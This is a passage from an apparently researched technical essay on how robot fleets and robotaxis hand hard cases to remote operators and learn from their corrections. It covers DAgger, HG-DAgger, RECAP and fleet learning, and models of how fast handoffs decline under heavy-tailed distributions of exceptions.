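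Part of her argument was about people who monitor an automated process for long periods and must suddenly take over. Waymo's agents don't monitor particular cars, so they avoid the boredom of long monitoring, but they start each request without having seen what led up to it.

Some evidence suggests that the mix of requests changes. Motional reported in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual static obstacles. After its cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding things, the share fell to about 6%. The letter doesn't establish that the remaining requests are harder.

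The prediction about practice depends on staffing. Suppose 1% of requests in the 600-robot fleet are hard and take five minutes each, while the rest are easy and take one minute. The robots then learn to handle 90% of the easy cases themselves, but none of the hard ones.

| | Requests per operator-hour | Hard requests per operator-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before, with 13 operators | 46 | 0.5 |
| After, with 3 operators | 22 | 2.0 |
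| After, with 13 operators | 5 | 0.5 |

If the company cuts its staff to match the workload, each remaining operator gets four times as much practice with hard cases. If it keeps all 13 in case of a surge, each gets as many hard cases as before but much less routine work. Each operator's practice with hard cases declines only if those cases become rarer faster than the company cuts its staff. In its letter, Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change accordingly, which suggests the first course.

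However, "hard" situations vary widely, and an operator may never have seen a particular one before. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands, its cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. One example is the rolling roadblock, in which a California police car weaves across every lane to hold back traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says a Waymo car tried to drive past one. He recalls being confused by his first one after moving to California, and a remote agent who has never driven there might be too.

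There is little evidence on whether operators lose their skills. The sessions in Jiang and colleagues' user study were far too short to measure a decline over months. The companies' letters include no figures on how accuracy changes as requests become rarer.

The letters describe training that could make up for a lack of practice. Waymo's agents train on playbacks of real events and must recertify every six months. May Mobility builds simulations from requests that its staff could have handled better. This kind of training can give every operator some practice with a situation that one operator met only once.

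Harder requests may also tire operators more, and the companies' working hours differ. May Mobility's staff work shifts of under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with lunch and other breaks.

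## Turning resolved exceptions into training data

A remote operator's answer gets one robot moving again, but it prevents later requests for help only if the company uses it to change how its robots behave, usually by retraining the policy on a record of what happened.

### Gaps that demonstrations leave

Collecting more demonstrations in advance can also prevent exceptions, but it helps less than one might expect because skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes. A person who always grips a bag near its center never shows the robot what to do once the bag has half slipped off the suction cups. A robot that imitates this person will eventually make a small error and end up in a state with no close match in its training data, where a larger error is more likely.

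Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can add up. Suppose a task takes T steps and, in the states the expert visits, the robot's policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the robot would average Tε mistakes per task. But an early mistake can put the robot off course for the rest of the task, which can raise the average to as much as T²ε. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

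The same problem appeared in two video games. In a racing game, a program learned to steer from a human player's laps. Training on more laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because most of the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the learner was trained on demonstrations from a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. It often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position the demonstrations didn't cover.

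### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger collects the missing examples by letting the policy make its own mistakes:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy performs the task, and the software records every state it visits. The expert may control some of the steps, so that a poor early policy doesn't spend all its time in useless states.
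3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each recorded state.
4. Engineers add these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data.
5. They train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of data. The program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15. In the Mario game, the program learned to free itself from obstacles because the expert had labeled those positions.

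DAgger also improves the bound on mistakes, from T²ε to roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policies visit, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert could always recover within about five steps, u would be about 5, and the bound in the example above would be 0.5 mistakes instead of 10. But if a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

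### Learning only from takeovers

Labeling every state is tiring, and *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that it can also make the labels worse. A driver who turns the wheel while the policy controls the car can't feel the effect of their steering, so they may steer differently from usual.

In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, a watching driver takes over when the car seems to be getting into danger and returns control once it is safe. The car is trained to imitate only the original demonstrations and the driver's actions during these takeovers.

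Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each policy started from 10,000 demonstrated actions, followed by five more rounds of training. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are too small to show that HG-DAgger is better than DAgger, and the team treats the road test as a reason for further trials. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily.

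The method suits only tasks in which a person can recognize danger and react quickly. That rules out many remote operators, who see a robot only after it requests help. A fleet can still learn from these operators' corrections, but only for exceptions that the runtime monitor detects, so the policy may keep making the mistakes that the monitor misses.

### What an intervention record contains

For each moment of a run, the software can store the camera images, the robot's position, the action the policy chose, any action the human took and what happened next. Someone can also label the whole run as a success or a failure.

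The human's actions serve as targets for the policy, but some are more useful than others. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robots on one-second sequences of actions. They generally used a sequence only if the human was in control throughout, so a takeover shorter than a second would usually have provided no targets. They also discarded the start of each takeover, when an operator may hesitate or move the controls abruptly.

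The moments before a takeover often show what went wrong. They can help train a monitor, such as Liu and colleagues' failure classifier, but a policy that imitated them would learn to repeat the mistake. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed at the moment of each takeover, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the car left the road about 20 times as often per meter when it started in a state where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in one where disagreement was below it.

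The periods when a watching human chose not to step in are informative too. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this choice as

P(takeover) = Φ(Q_human − Q_robot − c),

where Q_human is the value of the action the human would take, Q_robot is the value they expect from the robot's next action, and c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If c is 1 and the human's action would be better by 2, they take over with a probability of 84%. If it would be better by only 0.5, the probability is 31%. The University of Southern California (USC) illustrates this with a robot moving quickly toward a glass on a countertop. Most people would step in if the glass were full, but fewer would if it were empty.

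When a watching human does not step in, the robot's action is probably not much worse than the one the human would have chosen. MILE trains the robot's policy together with a second network that estimates what the human expects the robot to do. It adjusts both networks so that together they predict when the human stepped in, and it also trains the policy to match what the human did.

In a test with a real arm, the robot had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. With MILE, it started with a policy that couldn't do the task and reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods struggled to improve. MILE also did well in simulation, but there the simulated human stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which probably gave it an advantage. A study with ten people provides more relevant evidence. MILE predicted their interventions better than a standard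 neural network did, and better than always predicting that they wouldn't step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the formula accounts only for the current moment, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

This kind of learning also requires someone to watch the robot. If operators see it only when it asks for help, an hour without an intervention may mean that the robot did well or that nobody saw its mistakes.

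### One click or a full correction

At 30 commands per second, a five-second correction by teleoperation gives the policy 150 actions to imitate. The crew chief's click on the torn bag adds only one point in one image to the record, and a remote assistant who confirms a road closure adds only a yes or no. If a policy turns images directly into motion commands, engineers can't train it to imitate a click, because the click contains no motion.

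A click is more useful when the software makes decisions in stages. The warehouse system first picks a grip point and then plans the arm's path, so the crew chief's click is a labeled example for the first stage. The click wouldn't help if the grip point was right but the arm approached too fast.

Simple answers can also improve the monitor. Whenever an operator replies that the robot's own plan was fine, engineers gain an example of a false alarm that they can use to retrain the monitor.

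### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Even full corrections have limits. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, point out that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts don't correct consistently, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. Their method, RECAP, which they developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds reinforcement learning, so the policy also learns from the results of its own actions:

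1. Robots attempt a task, sometimes with an operator who takes over to correct mistakes. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Engineers train a second network, the value function, to estimate how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
3. The software uses these estimates to judge each action. Suppose the estimate is 100 steps, and 10 steps later it is 80. The robot has gained 10 steps on the forecast, so the action was good. If the later estimate is 95, the robot has lost 5.
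4. Engineers retrain the policy on all the data, marking each action as good or bad according to whether its gain exceeds a threshold. They mark every human correction as good.
5. At work, the policy always receives the "good" mark as an input, so it produces the kind of action that carried this mark in training.

The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without imitating their mistakes. Amin and colleagues report that on some of the hardest tasks, including folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. The company ran these tests itself, and they measured success and speed, not requests for help.

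*Learning while Deploying* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. One shared policy learned eight tasks from the robots' own attempts and from human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95%. It improved most on the longer tasks, some of which took three to five minutes.

### Collective Experience Learning

Both of these projects used human corrections while the robots were learning on the job. Chao Yu and colleagues wanted to eliminate such corrections after the initial training, because a company can't easily add skilled operators as fast as it adds robots. In their approach, Collective Experience Learning, robots pool their experience to improve a shared policy.

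The policy for each task started from human demonstrations and HG-DAgger corrections. The robots then worked on their own, and training continued as follows:

1. An operator labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Successful attempts go into a shared collection, and failed ones serve only as search queries.
2. The software takes up to three seconds from near the end of a failed attempt. It leaves out the last third of a second, when the task may already have failed.
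3. It searches the successful attempts for similar stretches, comparing image features and the positions of the robot's joints. A matching stretch may last up to about twice as long as the query.
4. It selects the ten closest matches, each from a different attempt, and adds a second before and after each one.
5. Training draws more often on the actions in these stretches. The policy never imitates the failed actions.

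The last step uses a weight w for each short sequence of successful actions. After each search, the weight becomes

w_new = 0.88·w + overlap,

where the overlap is the share of the sequence that lies inside a selected stretch. Suppose two sequences start with a weight of 1. After ten searches, one that was never selected has a weight of 0.28, while one that lay fully inside a selected stretch every time has a weight of 6.3. Training then uses the second about 23 times as often. If many robots fail while closing a phone box, for example, the policy gets extra practice on successful examples of closing it.

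Chao Yu and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two robots that had not supplied any training data. The robots made 120 attempts per task without help. The "before" figures are for the policies trained on demonstrations and corrections.

| Task | Robots used in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting two flowers and a leaf in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
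| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Tightening two screws on a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories in a box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The gain on the flowers comes from a single attempt, but the gains on the other tasks are too large to be due to chance. Human operators controlling the robots remotely did worse than the final policies on every task, and succeeded at phone packaging only 75% of the time. Still, much of the improvement came from human corrections, which raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. The robots' own experience then raised it to 97.3%.

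The method seems sensitive to how much data it has and how it selects examples. With 16 robots, success at phone packaging reached only 86.7%. When the team turned off the search and trained on all successful attempts equally, success dropped to 64.2%, well below the starting point. With only eight robots, the full method made the policy worse at both phone packaging and stool assembly. Each robot worked for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the results don't show whether 96 robots are better than 16 working six times as long.

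In the same tests, a version of RECAP averaged 11.5 percentage points lower. But the team used its own implementation and ran only one round of it, so the comparison is weak evidence against RECAP.

People still did a lot of the work, labeling outcomes, resetting the scene and watching for safety. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, or about 15 per robot-hour, and each attempt needed a label. A parcel arm might need less of this help, since its software can register a failed pick and the next item is already in place.

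The study also measured success, not handoffs, and the robots had no monitor to decide when to ask for help. The monitor in the earlier parcel example catches 90% of exceptions and raises a false alarm on 3% of ordinary work. If the robots had used it and every failure counted as an exception, handoffs at phone packaging would have fallen from about 211 to 45 per 1,000 attempts, a 79% drop, compared with a 92% drop in failures.

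The method may find nothing useful for a new kind of exception. If no robot has lifted a torn bag, the search can return only recordings of something else. A human correction could provide the first successful example, which the software could retrieve after later failures.

### Why a fix may not last

Exceptions are hard to learn from because they are rare. If a company adds ten picks of torn bags to a training set of 100,000 picks, they make up 0.01% of the data and may have little effect. Engineers can sample them more often during training, or give interventions more weight, as a method called Sirius does. But a policy trained on the same ten bags thousands of times may learn to handle only those ten.

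A correction made on one robot may also fail to transfer to another. When Chao Yu and colleagues applied HG-DAgger with only one robot, the resulting policy could do worse on the three hardest tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone. They suggest that it had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Corrections from several robots improved the results, though success on stool assembly fell again with the largest fleets.

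Retraining can also damage older skills. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that helps with torn bags may make the robot worse at lifting boxes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. DAgger reduces the risk by training each new policy on all the data so far. RECAP also trains on all the data collected for the task, and it starts each round from the original pre-trained model. Amin and colleagues found that restarting this way helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds, but they think continuing from the latest version might work too.

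Collective Experience Learning seems more exposed to this problem. It keeps only recent successes and leaves out the original demonstrations and corrections, so examples of a situation that has become rare will eventually disappear from the data. The tests couldn't show whether learning one task harmed another, because each task had its own policy. A company could check for forgetting by testing each new model on past exceptions before releasing it.

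Operators can also give conflicting demonstrations. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act partly on what they remember, so even an expert may respond differently to the same situation. If one operator steers left around a box and another steers right, a policy that learns the average will drive into it. Diffusion policies can represent both routes, but they will also reproduce an operator's bad habits.

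Engineers can try to filter out poor corrections. In each training step of the HG-DAgger stage, Chao Yu and colleagues excluded the actions that the policy reproduced least accurately. They acknowledge that a poor fit doesn't prove the human was wrong. Corrections for unfamiliar situations are likely to fit poorly at first, so such a filter could remove the examples the robot most needs.

### Fixes outside the policy

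Some exceptions don't require retraining. Once a remote assistant confirms that a street is closed, a company can add the closure to a shared map, much as Waymo marks blackout areas, and its other cars can then avoid the street without asking for help. But if nobody removes the closure when the street reopens, the cars will keep taking a detour, and they won't send any requests that would reveal the error.

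Engineers can also write a rule by hand. For example, after a failed pick on clear plastic, a rule could make the arm try again at least 5 centimeters from the first spot. A rule like this leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting, and engineers can remove it if it doesn't work. However, it covers only the cases they thought of, and a large set of rules is hard to test because the rules may conflict. Engineers write some rules to increase handoffs, such as one that makes a car check with a person before it passes a school bus.

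A map update can reduce the handoff rate as much as retraining, but only in the places it covers. If a company has relied mainly on map updates, its handoff rate will probably rise again when it expands to a new city.

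## Why handoffs are expected to become rarer, and how fast

Once a robot has learned to lift torn bags, the crew chief gets no more requests about them. The expectation that handoffs will keep falling extends this to exceptions in general, and it depends on five premises:

- Exceptions fall into types that recur.
- The robot notices an exception when it meets one.
- A correction fixes the whole type.
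- The environment stays the same.
- The rule for asking stays the same.

None of these is strictly true, but most of the ways they fail would slow the decline or stop it early rather than prevent it.

### Objections to the premises

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, doubts in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that exceptions recur often enough. He uses "edge case" for anything that is missing or too rare in the training data, and argues that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many, partly because ordinary things can combine in new ways. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let them cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign around.

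Handoffs can decline even if the list of types is infinite, as long as some types are common enough to come up again. Situations belong to the same type if one correction fixes them all, even if they look different. For example, a policy that learns to check who is holding the pole has dealt with many combinations at once.

Koopman also points out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident when they act on edge cases. When a monitor misses an exception, the robot gets no correction, but the company has another chance whenever that type of exception recurs. A monitor that misses one case in ten therefore delays corrections only slightly. If it misses every case of some type, however, the robot may never learn to handle that type.

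A correction may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad behavior is hard to remove when one network learns the whole path from sensors to driving, but he calls this speculation. Other corrections clearly work, as in Chao Yu and colleagues' experiments. If a later attempt can succeed, a failed correction will only slow the decline in handoffs.

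Changes in the environment are harder to dismiss. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) warned that any software update or change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience. He was discussing crash statistics, but handoff rates have the same problem. However, a new style of packaging adds new types of situation without undoing what a robot arm has learned about torn bags, and the company can count the new types separately.

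The rule for asking can change too. A company can cut its handoff rate overnight by loosening the monitor, or hold it flat with a handoff budget. It can get a better measurement by running each new release on the same recorded situations, with the same risk threshold, and counting how many would still lead to a request.

### The basic decline

A case is any situation that was an exception for the original policy. Let p_i be the share of cases of type i, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose the robot hands off every case of a type until a human has resolved one, then handles that type on its own.

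The next case then needs a human only if its type has not come up in the previous n cases. The probability that the next case is of type i is p_i, and the probability that none of the previous n cases was of that type is (1 − p_i)^n. Multiplying the two and adding up over all types gives the expected share of cases that still lead to a handoff:

R(n) = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n.

If 20 of the parcel arm's 1,000 picks are cases and R is 10%, the arm hands off 2 of those 20, plus any false alarms.

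*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this formula for a program that memorizes labeled examples and outputs "undefined" for new inputs, which is much like a handoff. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) obtains it from a general model of how people, organizations and machines gain experience.

With 1,000 equally likely types, every p_i is 0.001, and R(n) is 0.999^n, or about e^(−n/1000). After 1,000 cases, the handoff rate is still 37% of its starting value because many of those cases repeat earlier types. Each further 1,000 cases cuts the rate by about 63%, so after 5,000 it is below 1% of its starting value.

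The formula assumes that each fix takes effect before the next case. If the company instead releases a new model every 1,000 cases, the rate falls in steps, so after 1,900 cases it is still the same as it was after 1,000.

### When some types are much rarer than others

Torn bags are probably much more common than parcels with a balloon tied to them. A power law is a simple way to represent such differences, with p_i proportional to i^(−a) for some a above 1. With a = 2, the second most common type comes up a quarter as often as the most common one, and the tenth a hundredth as often. A smaller a gives a heavier tail, so rare types make up more of the total.

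The handoff rate then falls much more slowly in the long run, and a rough calculation shows why:

1. A type that makes up much more than 1/n of cases has almost certainly come up already, so the remaining handoffs come mostly from types with p_i of about 1/n or less.
2. Since p_i is proportional to i^(−a), these are the types beyond rank m, where m is about n^(1/a).
3. The shares of all types beyond rank m add up to roughly m^(1−a).
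4. Substituting n^(1/a) for m gives a rate proportional to n^(1/a − 1).

For a = 2, the handoff rate is about 0.69/√n, so handoffs become ten times rarer when experience increases a hundredfold. For a = 1.2, the same increase only cuts the rate roughly in half.

| Cases so far | 1,000 equally likely types | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 35% |
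| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 24% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 16% |

With a = 2, the robot improves very quickly at first because a few common types account for most of the cases. Handoffs fall by 93% in the first 100 cases, but take another 9,900 cases to fall by a further factor of ten. A company that judged by the early drop might therefore expect handoffs to disappear much sooner than they would.

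Under a power law, each doubling of experience cuts the rate by the same fraction, which is 29% for a = 2. Novikov points out that manufacturers have long known this pattern. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labor per aircraft fell by a constant fraction each time the total number of aircraft a factory had built doubled.

A real list of types may be long but finite. Hutter shows that in that case the decline eventually becomes exponential, as with equally likely types, though this can take a long time. He tested the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book, treating each distinct word as a type. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The share of new words followed a power law fairly well for a while, then fell faster as the unseen words ran out.

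The formula describes a learner that memorizes types one by one, and Hutter calls it "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. Some evidence suggests that neural networks behave similarly, however. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied networks that learn to classify artificial data in which some features are much rarer than others. After a long initial phase, the error fell with the same exponent as in the formula. But when networks learned to predict the next item in a sequence, the frequencies of the features didn't affect the long-run rate of decline. Both tasks used artificial data, so neither result helps much in estimating a for parcels or streets.

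Estimating a from a company's handoff curve is also difficult. Novikov shows that several mechanisms produce the same power law, and that observed data can hardly distinguish them. For example, if 1,000 types were equally common but some were much harder to fix than others, the average could also follow a power law for a long time, so a slow decline doesn't establish that the exceptions have a heavy tail.

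The counts are also noisy once handoffs become rare. After 10,000 cases with a = 2, the next 1,000 should produce about 7 handoffs, but anything from 2 to 12 would be unsurprising. A company couldn't tell from those 1,000 cases whether its latest release had reduced handoffs by a third.

### Imperfect fixes, new types and new cities

Suppose each correction works with probability g. In any one case, type i comes up and gets fixed with probability g·p_i, so the formula becomes

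R(n) = Σ p_i · (1 − g·p_i)^n.

If only a fraction g of corrections work, a robot learns about as much from n cases as it would from gn cases if every correction worked. When only a quarter work, a robot facing 1,000 equally likely types of situation needs 4,000 cases for its handoff rate to fall to 37%. Under the power law with a = 2, the handoff rate after the first few cases is twice what it would be if every correction worked, but each hundredfold increase in experience still cuts it tenfold.

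Some types may have a g of zero, such as instructions that remain ambiguous however much data the robot has. The handoff rate cannot fall below the share of cases that belong to these types.

Forgetting can also keep the handoff rate from falling to zero. In one version of Novikov's model, each time the learner encounters a type of case, it masters that type with probability w if it hasn't already, and forgets it with probability u if it has. The share of cases the learner can handle then levels off at w/(w + u). With w = 95% and u = 5%, the robot would still hand off 5% of cases no matter how much experience it had.

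A world that keeps changing has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of cases are always of a new type that never recurs, and the rest follow the power law with a = 2. After 10,000 cases the handoff rate is about 1.7%, including 1 percentage point from the new types. After a million cases it is about 1.07%. A hundredfold increase in experience cuts the handoff rate by only 37%, and no amount of experience can take it below 1%. On the parcel arm, a floor of 1% of cases would mean one handoff in 5,000 picks, which the company might accept.

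The rate can also jump. Suppose a robotaxi company has collected 10,000 cases in one city, where a = 2 and the rate is 0.7%. It then expands to a second city, which supplies half of its cases from then on. Half of the second city's cases are of types the cars have already met in the first, and the rest come from a new list of types with its own power law.

| Further cases, both cities together | Share handed off |
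|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |

The average handoff rate returns to its old level after the company has collected about as many new cases as it had before. If the company opens in another city before then, as Waymo might given its rapid expansion, it could report a flat or rising average even while its cars were improving in every city. Adding new product lines to a warehouse would have the same effect.

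### Fewer requests per robot, more in total

A growing fleet gains experience faster, but it also has more robots sending requests. If the fleet doubles in size every year, its total experience also roughly doubles every year, because most of its operating hours are recent. Total experience, n, therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, N.

With a = 2, requests per robot fall as 1/√N, so total requests from all N robots grow as √N. If the fleet grows a hundredfold, each robot requests help a tenth as often, but the company receives ten times as many requests.

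The 600-robot fleet described earlier kept ten operators busy on average. At 60,000 robots, it would keep 100 busy, compared with 1,000 if the robots did not learn. Each operator would cover 600 robots instead of 60, but the company would still need to hire more operators as the fleet grew. For a general a, the number of busy operators grows as N^(1/a), so with a = 1.2 the larger fleet would keep about 460 busy.

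With 1,000 equally likely types, total requests would eventually fall toward zero even as the fleet grew, but with a floor they would eventually grow in proportion to the fleet. False alarms also grow in proportion to the fleet unless the monitor improves, so a company with many false alarms would benefit less from learning than these figures suggest.

### Estimating what is still unseen

All of these forecasts depend on how many cases belong to types that the robot has not met yet. Statisticians call the total probability of unseen types the missing mass, and have ways to estimate it from a log. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the problem goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate is very simple:

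share of new types among future cases ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (cases seen).

Suppose a warehouse has logged 200 cases: 90 torn bags, 60 crushed boxes, 30 items in shiny wrapping, 12 loose straps and 8 problems that each came up once. The Good-Turing estimate is 8/200, so about 4% of the next cases should be of a type the log doesn't contain.

This works because a case in the log would have been new, had it come last, only if no other case had the same type. That is true of 8 of the 200 cases. The formula gives the same answer. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of n · p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives R(n − 1), the expected handoff rate after n − 1 cases.

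The estimate works particularly well when the tail is heavy. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the estimate converges to the true value for distributions with power-law tails, although slowly. With a = 2, halving the typical relative error takes a log about 16 times as long.

No such guarantee holds for every distribution. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) notes that the estimate fails for geometric distributions, such as one in which each type is half as common as the one before. In that example, the expected number of types seen exactly once stays at about 1.4 however long the log gets. The actual count might be 0 in one log and 3 in another, so the estimate's error stays large relative to the small quantity being estimated.

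For robots, keeping the right log may be harder than doing the calculation. If a company records only handoffs, a type of situation stops appearing in the log once the robot learns to handle it. If every fix worked perfectly, each type in the log would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be 100% no matter how capable the robot was. The log also has to include the torn bags that the arm now lifts without help, so a person or a system has to identify them as torn.

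The result also depends on who sorts the cases into types. The estimate will be much too high if an engineer files every torn bag as a new type because no two tears are alike, and too low if the engineer files every problem with a bag under one heading. A missed exception doesn't appear in the log unless someone discovers it later.

### Reliability growth

Engineers faced a similar forecasting problem with hardware long before robots learned from corrections. A team tests a machine, fixes the causes of its failures and tests it again. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported that the average failure rate since the start of testing tended to follow a straight line when he plotted it against total operating time, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot is a power law. Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later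 turned this into a statistical model, which engineers call Crow-AMSAA. In this model, the expected number of failures up to time t is

N(t) = λ · t^b,

and the current failure rate is b times the average rate since the start. If b is below 1, the machine is improving.

In the formula for robots, the number of handoffs up to case n grows as n^(1/a). If cases arrive at a steady pace, this is a Crow-AMSAA curve with b = 1/a.

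Suppose a fleet makes 100 requests in its first 1,000 robot-hours and 400 in its first 16,000. Robot-hours have grown 16-fold and requests fourfold, so the exponent b is 0.5. The average since the start is one request per 40 hours, but the current rate is one per 80 hours. If nothing else changes, the total should reach 800 at 64,000 hours.

Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, this forecast needs only a log of handoffs. But the fitted curve falls toward zero with no floor. If brand-new types caused one request per 400 hours, they would make up only a fifth of the current rate at 16,000 hours, so the curve could fit the past well and still forecast far too few requests in later years. The forecast also doesn't account for a move to a new city.

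### Koopman's two lists of surprises

A long test can be a poor guide to future improvement if surprises are spread across enough rare types. In slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary self-driving cars. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and both drive a billion miles in testing. The first car's surprises come from 100 equally common types, and the second car's come from 100,000.

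| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of types seen | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixes | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Good-Turing estimate from the test log | practically 0% | about 99% |

The first four rows follow from Koopman's figures, and the last applies the Good-Turing estimate to his example. Both cars have about 1,000 surprises in the test, and their engineers fix every problem they see. The first car becomes nearly free of surprises, while the second improves by 1%. The engineers could tell which car they had by counting repeats, because each type of surprise would appear about ten times in the first car's log, while almost none would appear twice in the second's.

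Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail of rare surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving cars and fixing failures as they occur. He argues that cars will also need a way to detect when they encounter a surprise. His examples show that this could happen, but they are not measurements of real roads, and one of his slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

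The argument weakens forecasts about handoffs less than forecasts about safety. If the second car recognizes its surprises in time and asks for help, the heavy tail mainly means that the company has to keep paying remote staff. At one surprise per million miles, the cost would be tiny. Koopman's more recent view is that robotaxis currently need remote assistants except within very narrow limits. He thinks companies are "easily a decade away" from catching enough edge cases to live with the remaining risk, if they can do it at all. His judgment is about roads, and a warehouse with a stable range of products could have a much lighter tail.

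### Learners that know when they don't know

Computer scientists have tried to prove that a learner can ask less and less often while making few mistakes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents one framework, called KWIK. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and then find out the right answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit.

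A KWIK guarantee bounds the total number of times the learner outputs "I don't know", however long the run, so the rate of these responses must fall to zero. Inputs can arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses, so the mix of situations can change. But the correct answers must follow a fixed rule from a class of rules given to the learner in advance.

The simplest KWIK learner memorizes every answer and asks once per distinct input. A learner that knows something about the rule behind the answers can ask far fewer questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar in which one regular starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict from the people present whether there will be a fight. With 10 regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorizes outcomes may need to see them all. An owner who knows that there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker, but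 not who they are, needs to say "I don't know" at most 90 times, because each time, the outcome rules out at least one possible pair.

However, a learner that must never make a mistake may have to ask many questions. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when certain of n yes-or-no features are all present, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes while learning the rule, but a KWIK learner may have to ask a number of questions that grows as 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with something like a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that are allowed a few mistakes so that they can ask fewer questions.

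A learner also has to ask more questions when people answer inconsistently. Li and colleagues give a bound of 185 questions, instead of one, for estimating how often people say "yes" to the same question to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers irreversible mistakes, such as a serious crash. At each step, the learner can act alone or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The aim is to make the learner's total risk of catastrophe approach the mentor's while the rate of asking falls to zero.

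The paper's first result, a negative one, is that without further restrictions, any learner whose rate of asking falls to zero can end up almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into so many sections that the learner can't ask about most of them, and it can't use an answer in one section to infer anything about the others. It has to guess in the rest and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over a long enough run the risks add up to near certainty.

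The positive result rules out such worlds by requiring the mentor's behavior to come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. It also assumes that advice carries over between similar situations:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

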